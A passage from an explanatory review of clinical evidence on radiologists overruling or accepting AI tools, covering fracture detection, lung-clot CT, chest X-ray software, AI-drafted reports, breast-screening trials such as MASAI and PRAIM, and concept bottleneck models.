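Nobody recorded when the radiologists opened the AI's output, so in some of the 144 disagreements the radiologist may have reported "no fracture" without ever seeing the AI's box. Others were hardly disagreements, because BoneView labels a finding "Positive" at 90% or above and "Doubt" between 50% and 90%, and the researchers counted both as positive. A radiologist who saw "Doubt" and decided against a fracture was resolving an uncertain result, but was counted as having rejected a firm one.

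The zero in the last row of the table is also suspect. Even if the AI's and radiologists' mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on the same case about five times in February. The overlap should be larger than that, because a faint fracture is hard for both to see. Gurabi and colleagues describe one such case, a 41-year-old woman with a wrist injury in whom both the AI and the radiologist missed a small chip fracture. An expert reviewed the discordant cases to refine the reference standard. If the cases on which the AI and radiologist agreed got less scrutiny, some shared mistakes were probably counted as correct. This would not change the score of 76 to 68, but it would make both accuracies too high.

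The November figures are the better guide to what a program could add, because the radiologists had not seen its output and the figures include mistakes that both made. The radiologists missed 68 fractures and raised 21 false alarms. If the hospital had counted a fracture whenever either the radiologist or the AI reported one, it would have missed 5 and raised 51 false alarms, and accuracy would have risen from 92.4% to 95.2%. The same rule lowered accuracy in Mardin, where positive cases were much rarer than fractures were in Budapest.

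Gurabi and colleagues cite a proposal by Loeffen and colleagues in which the radiologist reads the film first and the AI then points out possible misses. *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Interpretation* describes a similar arrangement for chest films, in which software looks for discrepancies after the report is finished so that it doesn't disturb the first reading. The radiologist still has to judge each alert, because some will be wrong. In the case of a 44-year-old man in Budapest who had kicked a stone, the AI marked a harmless extra bone at the ankle as a fracture.

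### Children with brittle bones

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different score for another commercial program, Milvue's SmartUrgences. The 336 images came from 48 patients at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, all with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. Two consultant paediatric radiologists, who knew why each child had been X-rayed and could see earlier films, agreed on 206 fractures.

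Seven other radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging drew boxes around suspected fractures, first without the AI and then, at least eight weeks later, with it. Pauling and colleagues found 86 instances in which at least five of the seven had contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24.

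The 88% is far from the even split in Budapest, but it is based on answers that a large majority gave in the first round, before anybody had seen the AI's output, not on overrides by one radiologist. A large majority is a much better judge than any one of its members.

When most of a group of radiologists agree, they are usually more likely to be right than one radiologist alone. Suppose each of seven radiologists is right on 60% of a set of difficult films, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least five of them will agree on about half of the films, and on those films the majority will be right 81% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from pooling seven opinions, and the rest comes from leaving out the films that split the group, where a single radiologist is most likely to be wrong. Real radiologists share some mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the London results show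 the same pattern. The radiologists who opposed the AI were right in all 26 cases where all seven did so, and in 50 of the 60 cases where five or six did.

The AI was also easier to outperform on these patients. Pauling and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90.1% for the same program in adults, but on these children's examinations it reached 74.8%, with a specificity of only 57.1%. Its makers had not trained it specifically for brittle bones, which can look unusual after repeated fractures and healing. Some of the children had metal rods in their legs, and four fifths of the fractures were already healing. The radiologists reached 83.4% without the AI, and they had many more AI errors to correct than they would in a typical emergency department.

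With the AI's output on the screen, the average radiologist judged 308 of the 336 images correctly, while the AI alone was right on 276. The radiologist's overrides must therefore have corrected 32 more errors than they introduced. The AI had made only 60 errors, so at most 28 overrides were wrong and at least 68% of the overrides were right. Even without a majority vote, a single radiologist's overrides clearly helped, because the program was poor at the task.

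### What the readers changed after seeing the AI

Pauling and colleagues also found that the average radiologist changed the answer on 50 images between the two rounds. Of these changes, 37 brought the answer into line with the AI, and 83% of them were right. In the other 13, the radiologist had agreed with the AI before seeing its output and disagreed afterwards, and only 47% of these changes were right. Many of these 13 were probably ordinary variation between two readings of the same film.

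The effect on individual fractures is more worrying. The average radiologist added 14 findings where the AI had drawn a box, of which about 12.6 were real fractures and 1.6 were false alarms. The radiologist also withdrew 35 findings where the AI had drawn no box, of which about 19 were false alarms and 16 were real fractures.

| Change that matched the AI, average per radiologist | Right | Wrong | Share right |
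|---|---|---|---|
| Added a fracture that the AI had marked | 12.6 | 1.6 | 89% |
| Withdrew a fracture that the AI had not marked | 19.0 | 16.3 | 54% |

The AI's boxes were good evidence of a fracture, but the absence of a box was nearly worthless as evidence because the program missed 80 of the 206 fractures. The radiologists still acted on both, so their sensitivity for individual fractures fell from 79.9% to 77.1% while their overall accuracy rose. The study's conclusion that specialists can work well with a weak program is right on average but leaves out the drop in sensitivity. The study also can't separate the AI's effect from that of a second look, because the AI always came in the second round and no group read the films twice without it.

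### Scans for lung clots

AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes about 17 months of CT scans at Northwell, a US health system, where radiologists had an AI program's results when looking for clots in the lung arteries. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 2% of scans, and the AI was right in 23% of those disagreements.

| Setting | Whose answer opposed the AI's | Radiologist right |
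|---|---|---|
| Budapest, November | Routine report, written without AI | 55% |
| Budapest, February | Routine report, with optional AI | 47% |
| London, children with brittle bones | At least five of seven specialists, before seeing the AI | 88% |
| Northwell, lung clots | Routine reading, with AI results | 77% |

For Northwell, the formula at the start gives more than three errors by the AI alone for every error by the radiologists alone. In 10,000 scans with 200 disagreements, the radiologist would be right in 154 and the AI would have caught a radiologist's mistake in 46. A hospital that always sided with its radiologists would be right in most disputes but would leave those 46 patients with a wrong result, which is why the researchers recommended a quality check.

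The four figures can't be ranked because the types of scan and the ways of counting differ too much. Even programs for the same task can perform very differently. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports a 2026 comparison of seven commercial programs on chest X-rays. Maiter and colleagues found large differences in sensitivity, specificity and the share of alarms that were correct. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with a different program may therefore need to override it more or less often than before, and cannot tell which unless someone there has counted the disagreements.

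### Four chest X-ray programs in Munich

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had the same five radiologists try several programs. Lemke and colleagues published the experiment in Academic Radiology in 2026, and EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes it. The study used 1,861 chest radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients, so the mix of healthy and sick people was that of an ordinary hospital rather than a test set full of difficult films. The radiologists, who had one to six years' experience, looked for infiltrates (patches of denser lung, often from infection), pleural effusion, pneumothorax, lung nodules, and masses in the central part of the chest.

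Each radiologist read the cases five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial programs, in random order and with 14 days between sessions. The reference standard was the final clinical report, plus CT findings for patients who had a CT.

None of the four programs consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several pairings of a radiologist with a program were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives increased. Three of the five radiologists became faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four of the five felt more confident. When using certain programs, some also asked a senior colleague for help less often, and in one pairing the radiologist recommended fewer CT scans.

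The absence of an overall gain is more convincing than the losses in particular pairings. Five radiologists, four programs and five findings make 100 combinations, and about five of these would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. The reference standard may also exaggerate the false positives. If a program marks a small, real nodule that the clinical report left out, and the patient never had a CT, a radiologist who accepts the mark is counted as having made a false positive. This affects effusions less, since they are usually easier to confirm on the film itself.

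Still, a rise in false positives is to be expected from programs that flag more findings than radiologists do. The RSNA, the North American radiology society, reported on an earlier comparison of four commercial chest X-ray programs at their manufacturers' thresholds. The software missed disease about as often as radiologists' reports did but gave more false positives. A radiologist using such a program has to reject the extra false positives to do as well as before, and can do better only by also keeping the real findings it flags.

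The 6 to 17 seconds saved per film add up to between 10 and 28 minutes over 100 films, which matters in a busy department. By contrast, the 227 radiologists in the earlier experiment took slightly longer with AI. Gurabi and colleagues cite a similar crossover study by Prucker and colleagues, which used three commercial programs for bone films. It also found shorter reading times and more confidence, but no significant gain in detecting fractures.

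Greater confidence is a doubtful benefit if accuracy stays the same. An inexperienced radiologist who feels surer and stops asking a senior colleague may save that colleague's time, or may miss a correction that the patient needed. Lemke and colleagues scored the radiologists' own readings, and according to EMJ, further trials would be needed to establish whether patients do better.

### When the AI writes the report

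The programs discussed so far assess particular findings. Newer ones draft the whole report, which the radiologist then edits, for example by deleting a sentence about a fluid collection that isn't there, adding a nodule that the draft left out, or changing "probable" to "possible".

The largest reported comparison concerns Aidoc's First Read. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), Aidoc released the results on November 30, 2026 and calls the study preliminary. Independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which ones radiologists had written with First Read. They rated each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, which radiologists use to score each other's work.

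| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc reports 45% fewer important discrepancies on CT with First Read and 31% fewer on chest X-rays. That is 20 fewer per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. *RADAR* (2026), which introduces a test of how well AI can review radiology reports, puts discrepancies at about 3–5% of routine interpretations. The rates without First Read look similar, so Aidoc's comparison group was probably not unusually careless.

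With so many reports, the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but how the reports ended up in each group matters more. *RADAR* notes that discrepancies are more common in emergency imaging, so if radiologists used First Read mostly for scheduled daytime scans, those reports would have contained fewer errors anyway. The same would be true if more careful radiologists adopted it first. Randomly assigning scans would rule out both explanations, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence than figures from the company that sells the product.

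First Read is also still investigational. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that First Read's chest X-ray version received the designation in June 2026. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, and is not an approval for sale.

### Errors left in the draft

Even a perfectly randomised comparison of final reports would not show what the radiologists' corrections contributed, because the errors in a final report include both those the radiologist left in the draft and those the radiologist introduced. In an invented example, drafts of 1,000 CT reports contain 100 important errors. The radiologists remove 80 and add 4, which leaves 24, or 2.4%. In another hospital, 1,000 drafts contain only 20 such errors, and the radiologists remove none and add 4. The final rate is again 2.4%, although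 the corrections reduced the number of errors by 76 in the first hospital and increased it by 4 in the second. To tell these cases apart, reviewers have to score the unedited drafts as well.

One outside evaluation scored uncorrected AI drafts. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the company Harrison.ai, cites a 2025 challenge that Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran with 117 cases and 113 participants. The participants found the drafts of an earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1, clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, and radiologists' reports in 79.6%. To match the radiologists' reports, editors would have had to repair about 41% of the unacceptable drafts without spoiling any acceptable ones. Newer models may need less repair. The participants also rejected about a fifth of the human reports, which suggests that they were strict, or that radiologists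 disagree about what a good report contains.

At Northwestern University in Chicago, radiologists edited AI drafts of X-ray reports during their normal work. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, reports that the drafts made documentation 15.5% more efficient without a decrease in clinical accuracy. Experienced radiologists rated reports written with and without the drafts but did not know which were which. *GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* adds that omissions and superfluous details were about equally common in both groups. So the radiologists seem to have corrected the drafts well enough to reach their usual standard. They may still have replaced some of their own typical errors with some of the AI's, since similar totals can contain different mistakes.

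Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes five radiologists who read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI-written preliminary reports. With the reports, they took 42% less time and were better at detecting some findings, including a widened central chest. A saving this large makes it more important to know how the time was saved, and total reading time doesn't show whether radiologists typed less, which is harmless, or spent less time on the image, which may not be.

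Omissions are probably the hardest errors to correct because nothing prompts the radiologist to look again, just as when the AI has not marked a disease. The children's fracture study suggests the same, since its radiologists withdrew nearly as many real fractures as false alarms when the AI had marked nothing. However, that program drew boxes, and nobody has shown that a missing sentence has the same effect as a missing box.

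Researchers can test how well radiologists correct AI drafts by giving them drafts with known errors. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used simulated AI drafts in a pilot with one qualified radiologist and two residents, who each reported 20 chest CT scans, half with a draft and half with a standard template. That gave 30 reports of each kind, so if 5% contained an important error, each group would have only one or two, far too few for a comparison. *RADAR* warns that errors made by inserting, deleting or swapping words may not resemble the mistakes that matter clinically, and that many of them can't be detected without understanding the image. A hospital that already uses drafts could avoid artificial errors by keeping each draft with the signed report and asking a reviewer to score both against the scan.

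## Breast screening trials and what happened to patients

The studies of chest films, fractures and draft reports scored the readings, but in breast screening, researchers have also followed women for two years after the mammogram to see who developed cancer. The main evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

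### One reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which half of the women got this standard double reading, without AI. For the other half, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10.

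1. An examination with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and an examination with a score of 10 went to two.
2. The radiologist saw the score from the start and read the images.
3. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then switched on the program's marks, which highlighted suspicious areas and gave each its own score.
4. The radiologist either cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests. Two radiologists could first discuss a difficult case at a consensus meeting.

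Only 7.2% of the women in the AI group scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader. The program also flagged roughly the top 1%. Radiologists decided whether to recall these women, but had instructions to do so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted the AI score to influence the radiologists. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, screening detected one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, but only six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. A faint shadow may therefore justify recalling a woman with a high score but not one with a low score. They hoped that radiologists who knew the score would miss fewer cancers in women with high scores and raise fewer false alarms in women with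 low ones.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next planned screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers. Some grow so fast that they were not yet present at the screening, some don't show up on a mammogram, and some were visible but the radiologist missed them. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis.

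Cancers found at screening are easier to count, but the count includes slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed the patient. Interval cancers have usually caused symptoms, so a fall in their number is better evidence that screening is finding cancers that would have done harm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in The Lancet in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). The table also includes counts from Hernström and colleagues and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

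| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The clearest result is that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. That group had only seven more false alarms. The reduction would save about 970 hours at 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume.

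The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher (p = 0.41). The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is just below that threshold. They would have needed more than half a million women in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

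ecancer's headline, which credits AI with fewer aggressive and advanced cancers, is therefore too strong. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). But even a gap as wide as 43 to 59 would arise by chance more than one time in ten if the two procedures were equally good.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Most of the 6.7-point rise therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and less than a third from having fewer interval cancers.

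In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have made the groups alike, so the extra 65 need an explanation. Some may be due to chance. Others may match cancers in the control group that won't be found until a later screening, in which case the AI group's cancers were diagnosed earlier. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless tumours.

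The types of tumour are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that the AI group had 58 more invasive cancers of 20 mm or less, and no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to spread beyond the milk ducts. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least abnormal-looking (100 against 67). Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team plans to study the next screening round. If the AI group's extra cancers were found early, there should be fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group in that round. The published results cover two years and do not include deaths from breast cancer.

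### Why the trial does not test overrides

The two screening procedures in MASAI differed in how many radiologists read each woman's images, whether the radiologists saw an AI score and marks, and whether they were told to recall women with the highest scores. In both groups, a radiologist could recall or clear anyone. The difference in sensitivity reflects all of these changes together, and radiologists' overrides of the AI could have raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

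Lång and colleagues nevertheless conclude that radiologists should have the final say, because false alarms did not increase. Their figures offer some indirect support. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the program placed 490 in the extra-high-risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added as many as 301 false alarms to the group's 617, an increase of almost half. But some of the 301 may have had cancer, and the recall figures don't show how many.

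Lång and colleagues also took the unchanged number of false alarms as a sign that automation bias had done no harm. But a low AI score could make a single reader overlook a cancer, as readers did in the experiments with wrong AI categories, and the number of false alarms doesn't measure that. Interval cancers are the right check for such misses. Their total did not rise, so any misses were probably offset elsewhere, but only a count of interval cancers by AI score could show whether they happened.

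The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the program. If so, that trust hardly changed how they handled its strongest warnings. They recalled 38.6% of the women the program rated extra high risk in the earlier period, and the totals imply about 40% in the later one.

Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the program on the control group's mammograms. Examinations with a score of 10 had two readers in both groups, so comparing them between the groups would show how radiologists' decisions changed when they could see the score and the marks. It would not show what would have happened if the radiologists had been unable to overrule the program.

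### Alerts that ask a radiologist to reconsider

The German study PRAIM recorded what radiologists did when software contradicted them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. Radiologists could choose to read with Vara, a commercial program, and at least one reader did so for 260,739 of the women.

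Vara tags the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these without help. If the radiologist judges one normal, Vara shows an alert and marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert.

| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
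|---|---|
| The program's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had judged the examination normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist rejected the alert | 1,156 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer after an accepted alert | 204 |

Radiologists thus overrode 52% of the alerts they saw. The alerts they accepted were useful, since 38% of the resulting recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of many, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of them independently. Also, 61 were in situ cancers, some of which might never have become dangerous.

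These figures don't show whether the 1,156 rejections were right. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge this and left the question to a follow-up of two to three years. Rejecting an alert is a mistake only if the woman had a cancer that further tests could have found at the time. Some of the women may have been recalled anyway because the other reader was suspicious.

Radiologists also overrode the program's "normal" tags. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer, which is 94 false alarms for each cancer found. Some people may consider this acceptable, since most of the healthy women needed only more imaging and just 82 of the 1,905 had a biopsy. But radiologists applied a very different standard to the alerts. If more than about 12 of the 1,156 women with rejected alerts had cancer, recalling all of them would have found more cancers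 per recall than recalling the women tagged "normal" did.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the examinations tagged "normal" had been delegated to the AI, with nobody reading them. The AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6%, and its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower, instead of 2.5%. On these figures, letting radiologists overrule a "normal" tag caught very few extra cancers and caused a good share of the false alarms.

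The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less alert. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations with this tag in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where the program had applied the same tag but the radiologists read without the AI viewer. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance.

It could also reflect how the groups formed. Women were not randomly assigned, and some radiologists used the AI viewer for the examinations tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected their main comparison statistically for this, which widened the gap in detection rates from 6.4 versus 6.0 per 1,000 to 6.7 versus 5.7. The counts of alerts don't depend on that correction, but they come from radiologists who chose to use the program.

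### Cancers that the AI flagged and radiologists dismissed

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm found radiologists reluctant to recall women flagged only by AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader, and a flag from any of the three sent the woman to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of flagged women who were recalled and the share of those recalled who had cancer. Multiplying the two gives the share of flagged women who were recalled and found to have cancer.

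| Out of 1,000 women flagged by | the AI only | one radiologist only |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 46 | 142 |
| Found to have cancer | 10 | 5 |

Although AI flags led to fewer recalls, they led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often as flags from one radiologist. This looks like automation neglect, and the researchers suspect that radiologists trusted a colleague more than the program. However, the numbers are small. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports 263 recalls after a flag from one radiologist, of which only about nine (3.4%) led to a cancer diagnosis.

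The high yield is also partly a result of strict selection. If radiologists recall only the most convincing 46 of 1,000 AI flags, many of those women will have cancer, however many cancers there are among the other 954. The researchers acknowledge that the AI might also have flagged signs that are hard for a person to recognise. The number of cancers among the 954 would show whether radiologists dismissed too many flags, and the researchers planned to look for these cancers once enough time had passed.

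*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study of human readers only, found that women whose mammograms were discussed and dismissed at a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer later than women whom both radiologists had cleared without a meeting. A flag can therefore indicate a higher risk of cancer even after experts have dismissed it.

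*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that about 45% of interval cancers in Norway had received the highest AI score, 10, at the previous screening. This suggests that many might have been caught earlier, but a high score helps only if the radiologist can find the tumour. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* reviewed 120 interval cancers with a score of 10. The AI had marked the correct location in 93, but only 25 (21% of the 120) were both correctly marked and clear enough that radiologists might have caught them.

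If both percentages hold generally, about 9% of interval cancers (45% × 21%) are ones that the AI flags correctly and a radiologist could be persuaded to recall. That is close to the 12% reduction in MASAI, though neither figure is precise. The reviewing radiologists also knew where each cancer had later appeared, which makes faint signs easier to recognise.

The AI can also mark the wrong spot in a woman who has cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers in women screened with a three-dimensional form of mammography. The AI had marked the cancer in 16 cases and only some other spot in 11. A radiologist who dismissed one of those 11 marks would have been right about the spot but would still have sent home a woman with cancer. Studies that count bad overrides should therefore record where the cancer was, as well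 as whether there was one.

### A trial of the overrides themselves

When a radiologist recalls a woman whose mammogram the program marked as normal, further tests soon show whether she has cancer. Researchers can count these overrides without a special trial, as they did in PRAIM. When a radiologist dismisses an alert, the woman usually goes home without more tests, and any cancer may take years to appear. A trial could isolate the effect of these dismissals.

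1. Radiologists read the mammogram, see the alert and record their decision, after a consensus meeting if necessary.
2. If they have dismissed the alert, a computer randomly assigns the woman either to stay cleared or to have more tests anyway.
3. Researchers compare the two groups' cancers, false alarms and biopsies over the following years, including interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening.

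The program, the readers and the images would be the same in both groups, so any difference would come from letting the radiologists' dismissal stand. Such a trial could also be far smaller than MASAI, because it would include only women whose care the override changes. If 2% of women with dismissed alerts develop an interval cancer, and immediate tests would cut that to 0.5%, about 860 women in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and another 536 accepted alerts did not lead to a recall, so one large screening programme could find nearly enough women in under two years.

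The tests would have to detect cancers that the radiologists could not see. Contrast-enhanced MRI is more sensitive than mammography, and there is a precedent in the randomised ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which an AI selects women for an additional MRI. A more sensitive test would also find more harmless tumours, so a simple count of cancers would again overstate the AI's benefit.

The two groups raise different ethical problems. Women who have more tests face worry, and perhaps a biopsy, after experts have cleared them. Ethics committees allowed MASAI and PRAIM to proceed without each woman's written consent, but that would be hard to justify here. Women who stay cleared would get the usual care, but the researchers would know about their alerts. If tests in the other group soon found many cancers, the researchers would have to stop the trial and call back the women who had stayed cleared.

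Radiologists might also dismiss alerts more freely if they knew that half the women would be tested anyway. Randomising only a small share of the dismissals would reduce this effect, but the trial would take longer.

The reverse of this trial would withhold tests from women whom a radiologist wants to recall but the program considers normal. That is very difficult to defend for an individual woman with a suspicious finding, even if only about one in 95 such recalls in PRAIM led to a cancer diagnosis. Lång and colleagues also note that the legal position of AI that reads without a radiologist is unsettled.

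A paired design can test an AI procedure without withholding standard care. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, describes a study of 31,301 women. Each examination went through both standard double reading and a procedure in which radiologists did not need to read the low-risk examinations. Under the AI procedure, radiologists read only 36% of examinations, the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The AI procedure could find more cancers overall and still miss some in the unread examinations, but the standard readings of the same women allow researchers to count those that a radiologist would have found.

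Radiologists behave differently when they reread old mammograms in a laboratory than when they screen patients, although laboratory studies are much easier to run than screening trials. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, half of the 758 test examinations showed cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of these examinations during routine screening, while those in the experiment flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it. Specificity was 96% in routine screening, compared with 67% in the experiment without AI and 85% with it. Part of the AI's apparent benefit therefore came from reducing false alarms that the experiment itself had probably caused.

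## Correcting the findings from which a model derives its diagnosis

With a concept bottleneck model, the radiologist corrects the findings, and the model recalculates the diagnosis from them. By contrast, dismissing a screening alert overrules the program's conclusion without identifying what the program misjudged. It also requires the radiologist to weigh the program's output against their own reading, which the 227 chest-film radiologists often got wrong.

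### How a correction reaches the diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe such a model as two functions:

c = g(x) and y = f(c).

Here x is the image, c is the list of findings and y is the diagnosis. The function g is usually a large image network, while f can be as simple as a weighted sum. A concept intervention replaces one or more findings in c with other values and computes f again. Since f receives only the findings, it always uses the corrected values. Some models also pass information straight from the image to the diagnosis. This can make up for findings missing from the list, but a correction may then have less effect, because the model can still get the same mistaken finding directly from the image.

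In a study of chest X-rays, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, give a table of how strongly a radiologist links 11 findings to various conditions. For heart failure, an enlarged heart has a rating of 2 (strong), and opacities and pleural disease each have a rating of 1 (weak). Suppose f uses these ratings as weights:

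score = 2 × enlarged heart + 1 × opacity + 1 × pleural disease − 2.5

probability of heart failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

The 2.5 and the patients in the table below are invented. Each finding has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the model diagnoses heart failure if its probability is above 50%.

| | Enlarged heart | Opacity | Pleural disease | Score | Probability of heart failure |
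|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, model alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Patient A, heart corrected | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Patient B, model alone | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Patient B, opacity corrected | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Patient B, opacity and heart corrected | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 60% |

In patient A, the model has missed an enlarged heart. Correcting that one value reverses the diagnosis, and the radiologist doesn't have to decide how much the finding should count toward it.

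Patient B has heart failure, and the model diagnoses it correctly even though it reports an opacity that isn't there and misses an enlarged heart. The two errors cancel out. If the radiologist removes the false opacity but overlooks the enlarged heart, her correction is accurate, but the model's diagnosis becomes wrong. The model returns to the right diagnosis only when she also corrects the heart finding.

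This can also happen with real images. *TRACE* (2026) presents a concept bottleneck model that assesses how a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Its developers tested it with oracle corrections, which simulate an expert who is always right by replacing the model's findings with the dataset's true labels. When they corrected more than two findings chosen at random, the model did worse than with no corrections. Its findings include tumour measurements, the percentage changes calculated from them, and whether each change passes a threshold. If someone corrects a measurement but not the percentage, the two contradict each other. When the developers corrected the most influential findings first, performance rose sharply over about the first five corrections.

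The function f can take forms other than a weighted sum. Rafferty and colleagues' own model estimates how likely each disease is to produce each finding, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the findings to the diseases. On films from MIMIC-CXR, its average AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a network of the same basic design that went straight from image to diagnosis. Listing the findings therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

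### Two corrections to a knee X-ray

Koh and colleagues tested corrections on knee X-rays from people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Their models graded its severity from 0 to 3 using ten findings about bone spurs, hardened bone and joint-space narrowing in different parts of the knee. Without corrections, the models' root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, was between 0.42 and 0.44. An ordinary network that didn't use findings had an error of 0.44.

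The researchers then made oracle corrections in a fixed order, starting with the findings whose true values had helped most on a separate set of patients. Correcting two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because most of the "true" findings came from a single reader, Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone. They add that only careful studies with people could establish this.

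Knee grading is a favourable test because radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, but findings on a chest film, such as an opacity, often fit more than one diagnosis.

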